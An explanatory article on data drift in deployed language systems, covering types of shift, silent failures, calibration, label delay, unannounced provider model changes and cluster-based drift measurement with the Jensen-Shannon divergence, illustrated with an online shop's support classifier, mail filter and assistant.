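# Data drift in deployed language systems: new chat topics, changing spam and prompts unlike those in testing

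## What is data drift, and where does it enter a language system?

Data drift is a change, after deployment, in the distribution of the data that a machine-learning system receives, relative to the data used to build or test it. For text, the distribution is the mix of topics and phrasings and how often each appears. Text drifts readily because people keep changing what they write about and how they write it, while a trained model stays the same until someone retrains it. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) point out that developers commonly assume data after deployment will look like the training data. They give three cases where this assumption fails: a new topic in customer chats, spam or phishing mail unlike the mail that trained the detector, and prompts to a language model unlike the prompts in its tests.

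The idea of drift predates these language systems. Schlimmer and Granger (1986) described STAGGER, a learning program that had to work out whether a failed prediction was noise or a sign that the concept itself was changing, in *Beyond Incremental Processing*. Žliobaitė (2010) credits them with the term "concept drift" in *Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview*. Researchers in different fields then studied the problem under different names, and Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) tried to bring this work together in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*.

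An online shop might run three systems of the kind Gupta and colleagues have in mind. A support classifier assigns each customer message an intent, or category of request, such as billing, delivery or returns. A mail filter decides which incoming emails reach the staff. An assistant writes answers to whatever customers ask, using a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text.

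### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a customer writes "Wrong size, how do I send these back?" Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the text. Embeddings are designed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, so "I'd like to return a pair of shoes" should land near the customer's message even though the two share almost no words. The model uses the embedding to compute a score for each intent. The intent with the highest score becomes the output ("returns"), which triggers an action, in this case a ticket for the returns team.

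The mail filter works in much the same way, with two possible outputs, and it either delivers the message or blocks it. The assistant differs in its output. Its model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete, so there is no short list of permitted outputs to check the reply against.

Most change enters through what people write, and some of it causes problems at the token stage. A newly coined word may break into fragments that carry little of its meaning, and a familiar word may acquire a new sense while its token stays the same. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand recent Korean coinages, treats new vocabulary as one form of language change over time and cites earlier findings that new names and shifting word meanings can affect a model's performance. Spammers exploit the same weakness when they write "v.ia.g.ra",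 which a person reads easily but a simple word filter misses.

Change can also enter at the embedding step, even when the text stays the same. Many classifiers take their embeddings from a separate language model, which its supplier updates from time to time. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) explains that operators typically assume the new version will give a text nearly the same embedding as the old one. If it does not, the classifier receives a different list of numbers for the same message. An operator who compares new embeddings with stored old ones would then see drift, even though customers are writing as before.

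Changes at the end of the pipeline matter too. If the shop closes its returns desk and gives the work to the billing team, the ticket will go to the wrong place even if every earlier step runs as before.

To detect drift, an operator compares production data, the inputs the deployed system receives, with a baseline. The baseline is a fixed sample of earlier data, often the training data or the first weeks of use. A monitoring tool measures the distance between them, for instance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The evaluation set, by contrast, is the fixed collection of test inputs on which developers score the system. It can differ from production data on the first day of deployment, before any drift has occurred. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a hand-made test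 set that gave higher scores than a set matched to real use.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for a message and y for the right answer to it: an intent for the support classifier, "spam" or "legitimate" for the filter. (For the assistant, y is any reply that a competent judge would accept, which is harder to pin down.) The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of meeting a particular message together with a particular right answer. By the product rule of probability it splits in two ways:

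P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each message occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the message. P(y) is the share of messages in each class, such as those about returns, and P(x|y) describes what the messages within a class look like. Data drift is a change in the joint distribution, and it is useful to identify which of these factors changed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, represented by P(y|x), does not. Suppose the shop launches a phone app and customers begin to send short messages full of abbreviations. The correct label for a billing question stays the same, but the classifier now receives many more messages of a kind that was rare in its training data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses the term "natural prompt distribution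 shift" for a version of this in language-model assistants. The term refers to a measurable difference between the prompts users send after deployment and those in the model's instruction fine-tuning, the stage of training that uses example requests and responses.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) compared a classifier's accuracy at spotting toxic comments between comments that mention women and all other comments. Its statistical test found a subgroup, making up at least 5% of the comments, for which accuracy fell by more than 5% because of covariate shift. The test found no evidence that the relation between comments and their correct labels had changed (a p-value of 0.83), and a difference in topics may explain the fall. Because the comparison was between two groups of comments rather than two dates, it shows that covariate shift can lower accuracy on text but gives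 little evidence of how often this happens over time.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. For example, a larger share of customers want to return things after the holidays, but they ask in the same words as customers who wanted returns in October. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call this prior probability shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They distinguish it from covariate shift by the direction of cause. Label shift is the natural description when the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift is the natural description when the features determine the class. By that reasoning, label shift fits support messages, because the customer wants a refund before writing, while covariate shift fits comments that moderators judge toxic by their wording.

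Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose the shop used to send "My parcel never came and I want my money back" to the delivery team and decides that the returns team will handle it from Monday. The same sentence then has a different correct intent. The operator made this change and so knows about it. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) studies this situation, in which the revised rule is available and software can work out directly which old training labels it overturns. More often, nobody announces the change. After an election, for example, a question about who holds some public office has a new answer, but the assistant's training data still contain the old one.

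The types of drift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Suppose the phrase "I want my money back" occurs in 2% of billing messages, 10% of returns messages and no delivery messages. If 60% of messages concern billing and 10% concern returns, then 10,000 messages include 120 billing messages with the phrase and 100 returns messages with it, so "billing" is the better guess. If billing then falls to 30% of messages and returns rise to 40%, the counts become 60 and 400, and "returns" is the better guess. Customers still mean the same thing by the phrase, and the messages within each class are the same as before, so this is label shift by definition. Yet P(y|x) has also changed, because the probability that a message with this phrase concerns returns has risen from 45% to 87%. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) make the general point in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*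 that, because the product rule links the factors, a change in one always brings a change in at least one other.

The distinctions between kinds of drift matter because operators usually have plenty of new messages but few or no new right answers, and what they can infer from messages alone depends on which factor of the joint distribution stayed fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, state that correcting a model from unlabelled data is impossible with no assumption about how the joint distribution changes. Under label shift it becomes feasible, provided that every class in the new data also appeared in training and the classifier can tell the classes apart. A pure concept shift, with P(x) unchanged, cannot be detected from the inputs alone. Žliobaitė (2010) gave such distinctions less weight, arguing that for practical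 purposes it does not matter whether a drift is "real" (a change in the right answers) or "virtual" (a change in the inputs).

### When only the mix changes

Overall accuracy can drop even if the model gets no worse at handling any type of message. Suppose the support classifier is right on 95% of billing messages, 90% of delivery messages and 60% of returns messages. If the holiday season changes the mix of billing, delivery and returns messages from 60/30/10 to 30/30/40, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 79.5%.

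| Intent | Accuracy | Share before | Errors per 1,000 messages before | Share after | Errors per 1,000 messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 95% | 60% | 30 | 30% | 15 |
| Delivery | 90% | 30% | 30 | 30% | 30 |
| Returns | 60% | 10% | 40 | 40% | 160 |
| All | | 100% | 100 | 100% | 205 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the three intents' accuracies, weighted by each intent's share of traffic. It starts at 0.60 × 95 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.10 × 60 = 90% and ends at 0.30 × 95 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.40 × 60 = 79.5%. The model and the right answer to each message have not changed. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points because 30% of traffic moved from an intent the classifier gets right 95% of the time to one it gets right 60% of the time (0.30 × 35 = 10.5).

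The calculation assumes that accuracy within each intent stays the same when the mix of intents changes. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds under label shift for any fixed classifier. The classifier's output depends only on the text of the message, so if returns messages look as they did before, it sorts them as accurately as before. If holiday returns read differently from ordinary ones (for example, with more mentions of gifts and fewer order numbers), the proof no longer applies and the 60% could rise or fall.

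Drift of this kind can also raise a system's accuracy without improving the system. If the mix had shifted to 80/15/5, accuracy would have risen to 92.5%, and the weakness on returns would have remained but been harder to see. Average accuracy alone is therefore not very informative, and an operator who wants to know what happened needs the accuracy for each intent. Measuring that requires correct answers for recent messages, which tend to arrive late, if at all.

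### Error rates in a mail filter

A mail filter's overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake it makes, and one kind can do much more harm than the other. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, notes that a false negative usually causes slight irritation, while a false positive can destroy an important message without a trace. He therefore calls accuracy an unrealistic and misleading measure of a spam filter.

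The false positive and false negative rates are each measured on one class only, so label shift changes neither, but it can greatly change what the user sees. Fawcett reports the mail of one person, Kristian Eide, whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. On the 32% day, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5% would let through 16 spam messages and about 673 legitimate ones for every 1,000 received, so about 2% of the inbox would be spam. On the 90% day, it would let through 45 spam messages and 99 legitimate ones, so 31% of the inbox would be spam. The user would reasonably think the filter had broken, though neither error rate had changed.

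Spam rarely involves label shift alone. New campaigns bring new topics and wording, which changes the mix of inputs, and they can also change how strongly particular words indicate spam. Fawcett observes that "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong predictors of spam until the wave of mail asking for help with moving money out of a Nigerian bank. For a filter that works from words, this is concept shift, because the same features now point to a different answer. *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany, Cunningham and colleagues, 2004) also describes both the data and the concept as changing, and attributes the change to spammers trying to get round the filter.

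Such a mixture is neither covariate shift nor label shift, since each holds one factor fixed. It includes concept shift, because P(y|x) has changed, but that term doesn't cover the new topics or the changing share of spam. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set mixtures aside because they considered them rarer than the pure kinds and impossible to solve. Ten years later, Bayram and colleagues wrote that the inputs and the right answers often change at the same time in practice. For mail, at least, the evidence favours the later view, and the pure kinds are best treated as components that can occur together in a single change.

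Practitioners use these terms even more loosely. They say "data drift" for a change in the inputs or for any change at all, and the meaning of "concept drift" has broadened too. *Learning under Concept Drift: A Review* (2020) observed that a growing number of publications used it for any change in the joint distribution, and used it that way too. Bayram and colleagues found that some papers used "concept shift" for a change in the right answers and others for any sudden change. So when a dashboard reports "concept drift", it helps to check what the software measured, because a comparison of inputs alone cannot show that any right answer changed.

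### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift also varies in its timing. In sudden drift, one pattern abruptly replaces another. For example, if a delivery company goes on strike on Monday morning, half the shop's messages might be about missing parcels by noon. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example from consumer behaviour.

In gradual drift, the old and new patterns exist side by side while the new one takes a growing share, as when customers move from email to the app a few at a time. Many researchers separate this from incremental drift, in which a single pattern changes a little at every step, as when everybody's messages come to include more and more slang. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes the same distinction between two coexisting data-generating processes and one process that is slightly modified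 again and again. With real text, it can be hard to tell which kind of drift is occurring.

Recurring drift is the return of an earlier pattern. The shop's surge in returns happens every January, and in Fawcett's analysis of spam from 2002, the word "christmas" spikes late in the year. If the baseline came only from October, every January would look new. Žliobaitė counts a seasonal change as drift only when its timing is uncertain, because developers can plan for it otherwise. Ice cream sales, for example, peak in summer but start to climb on a different date each year.

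Real streams combine these patterns. Paul Wouters collected the spam he received in 2002, and Fawcett analysed the archive. Terms such as "free" and "click" came back at intervals throughout the year, while the vocabulary of the Nigerian scam surged in a single week. Because spam combines constant, periodic and episodic behaviour, as Fawcett concluded, no single speed of response suits all of it.

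Drift is also hard to tell from noise, the problem Schlimmer and Granger started from. One odd message is an outlier, and Gama and colleagues are explicit that an outlier calls for no adaptation. But the first few messages of a gradual drift look just like outliers, as Žliobaitė points out, and only later messages show which they are. Bayram and colleagues cite a proposal to count a new pattern as drift only if it lasts for at least two points in time. Such a rule screens out momentary disturbances, but it also delays recognition of every real change a little.

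## Why can a model get worse without anyone noticing?

Ordinary software often fails in ways that monitoring tools can catch, such as crashing, timing out or returning an error code. A classifier that receives messages unlike its training data usually still runs at its normal speed and returns answers in the normal format. If those answers get worse and no error, alarm or complaint reaches the operator, the result is a silent failure.

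*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a failure as "evaluation-blind" if every measurement the operator has in place, such as error rates, response times and test scores, stays within the range it shows when the system works properly. The blindness is incidental if some available signal would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the measurement, and structural if no available signal could. If the shop's staff forward misrouted tickets by hand and nobody counts how often, the blindness is incidental, because a count would reveal the failure. A mail filter that deletes suspect messages on arrival creates structural blindness, because nothing remains to show that a message was legitimate.

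### An answer in the right format

Suppose the shop launches a loyalty scheme and customers start asking where their points have gone. The classifier knows only billing, delivery and returns, and a function called the softmax turns its score z for each into a probability:

p(intent i) = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all intents j)

If the scores are 4 for billing, 1 for delivery and 0 for returns, the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. Apart from rounding, they always add up to 100%, so the classifier assigns every message to one of the three intents unless its developers have added a way to detect out-of-scope messages. A question about points may well mention an account or a balance, which would raise the billing score and send the ticket to the billing queue, where it looks like any other.

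An assistant's wrong answers can also read as well as its right ones. Bajaj cites the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, though drift may not have caused the mistake.

### Confidence under shift

An operator might try to detect unfamiliar messages by watching for a drop in the classifier's confidence, the probability of the intent it chose. Whether confidence drops depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.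 If half the messages have 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other half have 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 percentage points.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. In the example above, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "billing" from 94% to 74%. Developers choose the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on a held-out sample. That sample dates from before deployment, so the same temperature may not suit later messages.

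Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this and several other methods on images, text and advertising data. Their text experiment resembles the case of the loyalty points. They trained a small neural network on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, and it reached 95.5% accuracy on new posts about those ten. Then they gave it posts on the other ten topics, for which every answer it could give was wrong, and text from an unrelated collection. Most methods were least certain on the unrelated text, as they should be. Uncertainty was a weaker warning on the unseen newsgroup topics. Only ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, were consistently less certain there than on familiar topics, and temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty at all. The result for unseen newsgroup topics is the relevant one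 for the shop, because a new topic in a support queue probably resembles the old topics more than it resembles unrelated text.

Ovadia and colleagues found that confidence became less reliable as the shift grew, for every method and on all the data they tried. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction did.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so confidence varied less than accuracy did. If drift brings harder questions, confidence would probably fall less than accuracy.

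Attempts to improve calibration have had partial success. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) examined add-on modules that estimate whether a language model's answer is right. These could improve calibration on the kind of task they were trained on, but the gains did not reliably carry over to programming and factual questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence when the data shifted, while a new training method brought confidence close to accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to give their confidence both before and after reasoning. On two unfamiliar sets of questions, this produced lower calibration error than the best method that gives a single confidence figure, though a gap remained.

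Low confidence is worth investigating, but a model's steady confidence is poor evidence that its accuracy has held up. The same caution applies to methods that use confidence to estimate accuracy without labels.

### Right answers that come late or never

The most direct check is to compare a model's outputs with the right answers, but those answers may arrive late. Label delay is the time between an output and the moment anyone learns whether it was right. For a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, the delay is one day. A misrouted support ticket may sit in the wrong queue for a week before someone forwards it. If a shop's assistant misstates a returns deadline, nobody may notice until the shop refuses the parcel.

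Delay can also distort the available accuracy figures. Suppose correctly routed tickets take two days to close and misrouted ones take ten. If an operator calculates accuracy from tickets opened and closed in the past week, the sample will contain only correctly routed ones, and the dashboard will show 100% whatever the true accuracy. Waiting until every ticket from a given week has closed removes the distortion, but a short surge of unfamiliar messages may be over by then.

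Operators never learn the correct label for some inputs, and the labels they do get are not a random sample. This is called selective feedback. With a mail filter, for example, users can report spam that reaches their inbox. But a legitimate message that the filter blocks sits in a quarantine folder that few people open, and its sender assumes it arrived. The operator therefore hears about missed spam (false negatives) but rarely about blocked legitimate mail (false positives), which is more harmful.

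An operator who relies on staff reports of missed spam can make the filter worse while appearing to improve it. Suppose 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones arrive each day, and the filter misses 5% of the spam and blocks 1% of the legitimate messages. Staff see 50 spam messages and lose 10 legitimate ones. After many reports, the operator makes the filter stricter, so that it misses 2% of the spam but blocks 4% of the legitimate messages. Staff now see only 20 spam messages but lose 40 legitimate ones. The filter still makes 60 mistakes a day, but staff see fewer of them.

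User complaints miss many of an assistant's mistakes. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. Often the user just left. In other cases, the reply answered a different question plausibly enough that the user did not object.

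A second language model agreed with 94% of a sample of the labels behind these figures, but two models can make the same mistakes. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign, which is a better indication of how often users who continue a conversation don't complain.

Potts and Sudhof also reran 2,000 of the single-message requests on four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies.

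Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is wrong. An operator who counts complaints will therefore learn most about the users best able to check the answers. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about a returns deadline can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code.

### What an average hides

An operator can avoid selective feedback by drawing messages at random and having staff check them. The difficulty then is sample size. Suppose the classifier normally routes 92% of messages correctly, questions about loyalty points grow to 4% of traffic, and the classifier misroutes every one of them. If it does as well as before on everything else, overall accuracy becomes

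0.96 × 92% + 0.04 × 0% = 88.3%

Accuracy has fallen by 3.7 points. For customers asking about points, the service has failed completely.

Suppose staff check 200 messages a week. The accuracy they measure varies by chance, typically by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of messages. With p = 0.92 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/200) = 0.019, or 1.9 points, so the real fall is just under two standard errors. A team that raises an alarm whenever the week's figure is more than two standard errors below 92% will get a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks. In any given week, it will have a slightly less than even chance of catching the loyalty-points failure.

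Pooling several weeks helps, at the price of a later answer:

| Messages checked | Weeks needed | Standard error | Alarm if accuracy is below | Chance of catching the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.9 points | 88.2% | 48% |
| 400 | 2 | 1.4 points | 89.3% | 74% |
| 800 | 4 | 1.0 points | 90.1% | 94% |

The table assumes that the new topic is at its full share of traffic throughout. If the topic grows gradually, data from the early weeks dilutes data from the later ones, and detection takes even longer.

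Staff are more likely to notice the problem if they read the mistakes as well as count them. A sample of 200 would contain about eight questions about loyalty points, all misrouted, among some 23 mistakes. In about nine weeks out of ten, there would be at least five loyalty questions, enough for an attentive reader to spot the theme. A breakdown of accuracy by intent may not show it, because loyalty points are not on the list of intents and so have no row. If staff record the nearest existing intent as the right answer, the misrouted messages are spread across billing, delivery and returns.

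Averages can also hide decline in models that predict numbers. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with 32 data series, none of them text, on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it after a randomly chosen delay. They divided the model's error after the delay by its error at the time of training. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. In some, the median error stayed low while the gap between good and bad cases widened, so tracking only the median would have missed the decline.

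The 91% figure is weak evidence of how often text classifiers decline, and Vela and colleagues deliberately excluded series with abrupt changes. Their more useful finding here is that one model could stay accurate for years on the same data on which another failed abruptly after a good first year. They conclude that drift in the data cannot fully explain ageing. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the same drift can harm one model and not another, because a series without sudden jumps can still contain a gradual change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

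### A test set that stays the same

Many developers rerun the evaluation set to check that performance hasn't dropped. If the classifier hasn't changed, this check can't detect drift, because the same model gives the same outputs on the same test messages. The shop's evaluation set dates from before the loyalty scheme, so the score would stay at 92% while real accuracy was 88.3%. The 92% would still be correct for the old mix of messages.

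A frozen test set can even make a repaired model look worse. If the shop moves missing-parcel complaints from the delivery team to the returns team and retrains the classifier to match, those complaints are still labelled "delivery" in the test set. The retrained classifier then scores lower than the outdated one until someone corrects the labels.

A score can also stay stable while qualities it doesn't measure change. Bajaj cites work by Pandey on AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

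### When the provider changes the model

A model can also change while its inputs stay the same. Many operators rent a language model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to a provider's servers. The provider can replace the model, compress it to save money, move it to different hardware or change the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt. These changes can make the answers worse even if customers write exactly as before.

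Bajaj's taxonomy does not separate these situations well. It sorts failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration (the link between the model and the surrounding application), evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Each class corresponds to a team that could fix the problem, so the scheme is useful as a checklist. But "model drift" covers both a silent update by the provider and a change in what users send, and an operator needs to know which occurred. Bajaj also counts the incidents in each class, but the counts are too weak to serve as failure rates because 14 of the 50 incidents are synthetic and the real ones include the Post Office Horizon scandal, which concerned accounting software. The label "silent" also covers failures that came to light through user complaints.

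Sending the same prompts again helps to tell a changed model from changed inputs. If the replies differ by more than their usual random variation, something in the system has changed. The frozen evaluation set works well for this test, although it cannot reveal new topics.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison of this kind, tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. In one test, the model had to reason step by step and decide whether a number was prime. Accuracy on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve. For the older GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The comparison shows how much accuracy can change for an operator whose software always requests the latest version. It is not evidence of a secret replacement, because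 OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates.

Many readers took the result to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), replied that a model may be capable of something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. They also found that the first version of the test was flawed because it contained only primes. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always "composite", and that the decline disappeared when they tested composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor later said that they had seen no evidence of lost capability, but that behaviour had changed on certain prompts.

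The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised test with both prime and composite numbers, in which the March model got most of each kind right. This weakens the suggestion that it was merely guessing "prime". The results still fit the distinction between capability and behaviour. When Chen and colleagues did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March but by almost nothing in June, when the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. The June model had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and a different prompt might have restored it. Either way, operators whose prompts were already in use lost accuracy.

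*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) later looked for changes that providers had not announced. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models, and recorded the probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-sample windows and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal variation. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and no provider confirmed a specific change. Two declined to share details, one of which said it makes changes regularly.

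A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects model changes using only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so even a slight change to the model can alter which one appears. The study monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found persistent changes in eight. One change matched an entry in a provider's public log, which said that requests for one Mistral model now went to a different model. Operators who had not read the log would have had no notice of the change.

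Even providers can miss such problems. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs degraded replies from Anthropic's Claude models for weeks in 2025, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the feedback was again selective.

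Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse in the spring of 2026 because of changes outside the model. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly. Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, so an operator who sent test prompts directly to the model would have found nothing wrong. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that opened a new session each time would have missed it even within Claude Code.

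## How is drift in text measured?

Most drift monitors use only the messages, because the correct answers arrive late or never. They compare messages from a recent period, called the window, with the baseline.

For numerical data, the usual tool is a histogram. To monitor the value of its orders, the shop could divide the range into ten bins, calculate the share of orders in each bin for the baseline and for the window, and compare the two lists of shares. Text has to be converted to numbers first, and an embedding has too many dimensions for a histogram. Ten bins per dimension make 100 bins for two dimensions, 1,000 for three and 10^384 for an embedding with 384 dimensions. Even two bins per dimension would make about 4 × 10^115. Almost every message would be alone in its bin, so the two histograms would hardly overlap even if nothing had changed.

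A separate histogram for each dimension avoids this rapid growth in the number of bins but doesn't show how the dimensions vary together. If two dimensions used to rise together and now one rises as the other falls, both histograms can look the same as before.

### Clusters as bins

Gupta and colleagues place bins only where the baseline has messages. Their method has five steps:

1. Embed every message in the baseline.
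2. Group the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with k points called centroids, assigns each message to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average position of its messages, and repeats until the groups settle. The operator chooses k.
3. Record the share of baseline messages in each cluster.
4. Embed each production message and assign it to the nearest of the old centroids, which stay where they are.
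5. Calculate the share of production messages in each cluster and compare the two lists of shares.

The histogram now has k bins, regardless of the embedding's dimensions. The clusters may not match the shop's intents, because k-means doesn't use labels. One cluster might contain delivery questions and another angry messages on any subject. A larger k gives finer resolution, and Gupta and colleagues suggest raising it as long as every cluster still has enough messages to estimate its share reliably.

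### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To compare the two lists, Gupta and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the baseline shares P = (p₁, …, p_k) and the window shares Q = (q₁, …, q_k), and let M be the list halfway between them, with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. The divergence is the average of two terms that measure how far P and Q each lie from M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) over all clusters

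KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of the difference between distributions. Suppose there are three clusters, and their shares move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4):

| Cluster | p | q | m | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1610 | −0.1245 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1170 | 0.1660 |
| Sum | | | | 0.0440 | 0.0415 |

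The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.043. With logarithms in base 2, its maximum is 1, which occurs when the lists have no cluster in common. A fifth of all traffic has changed cluster here, so a small score can reflect a large change.

Some tools report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.21 in this example. Others use natural logarithms, which give 0.030 for the divergence and 0.17 for the distance. Scores from two tools are therefore comparable only if both use the same formula.

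A direct Kullback-Leibler comparison of P with Q divides by zero if a cluster has baseline messages but none in the window. The population stability index, the dominant drift measure in industry, has the same defect, as Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their midpoint M instead. M is above zero wherever either share is, so the divergence always has a value, and Ba recommends it as the default when some categories are small. It also works on categories other than clusters. Microsoft's *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, for example, applies the distance to category shares that stand in for private text.

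### A new topic in an old cluster

The clustering method can miss new topics, because step 4 assigns every new message to an old centroid, however far away it is. Suppose for simplicity that the shop has three clusters matching billing, delivery and returns, with baseline shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Questions about the loyalty scheme then grow to 4% of traffic, and all of them land in the billing cluster. The shares become 61.6%, 28.8% and 9.6%, and the divergence is about 0.0002.

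The score can even be zero. If the shop fixes a fault in its invoices in the same month, ordinary billing questions might fall from 60% to 56% of traffic. The loyalty questions then make up exactly the missing 4 percentage points, so the shares don't change and the score stays at zero, even though the classifier misroutes all of the new messages.

An operator can cover part of this gap by also tracking how far messages lie from their nearest centroid. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a related signal for language-model assistants, the share of messages that the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN leaves unassigned because they lie in sparsely populated regions. If this share keeps rising over several batches, the system clusters the messages again at a finer scale. A rising share is a sensible sign of new topics, but nobody has yet measured how often the rule catches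 real ones or raises false alarms on production traffic.

### Tests on three datasets and one search bar

Gupta and colleagues tested their method in 2023 on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. They created drift in the posts and comments by changing the proportions of known categories, such as posts about science. They compared reviews from 2006 and 2007 with reviews from later years. They tried six ways of turning text into numbers and preferred the ones whose drift scores responded most strongly.

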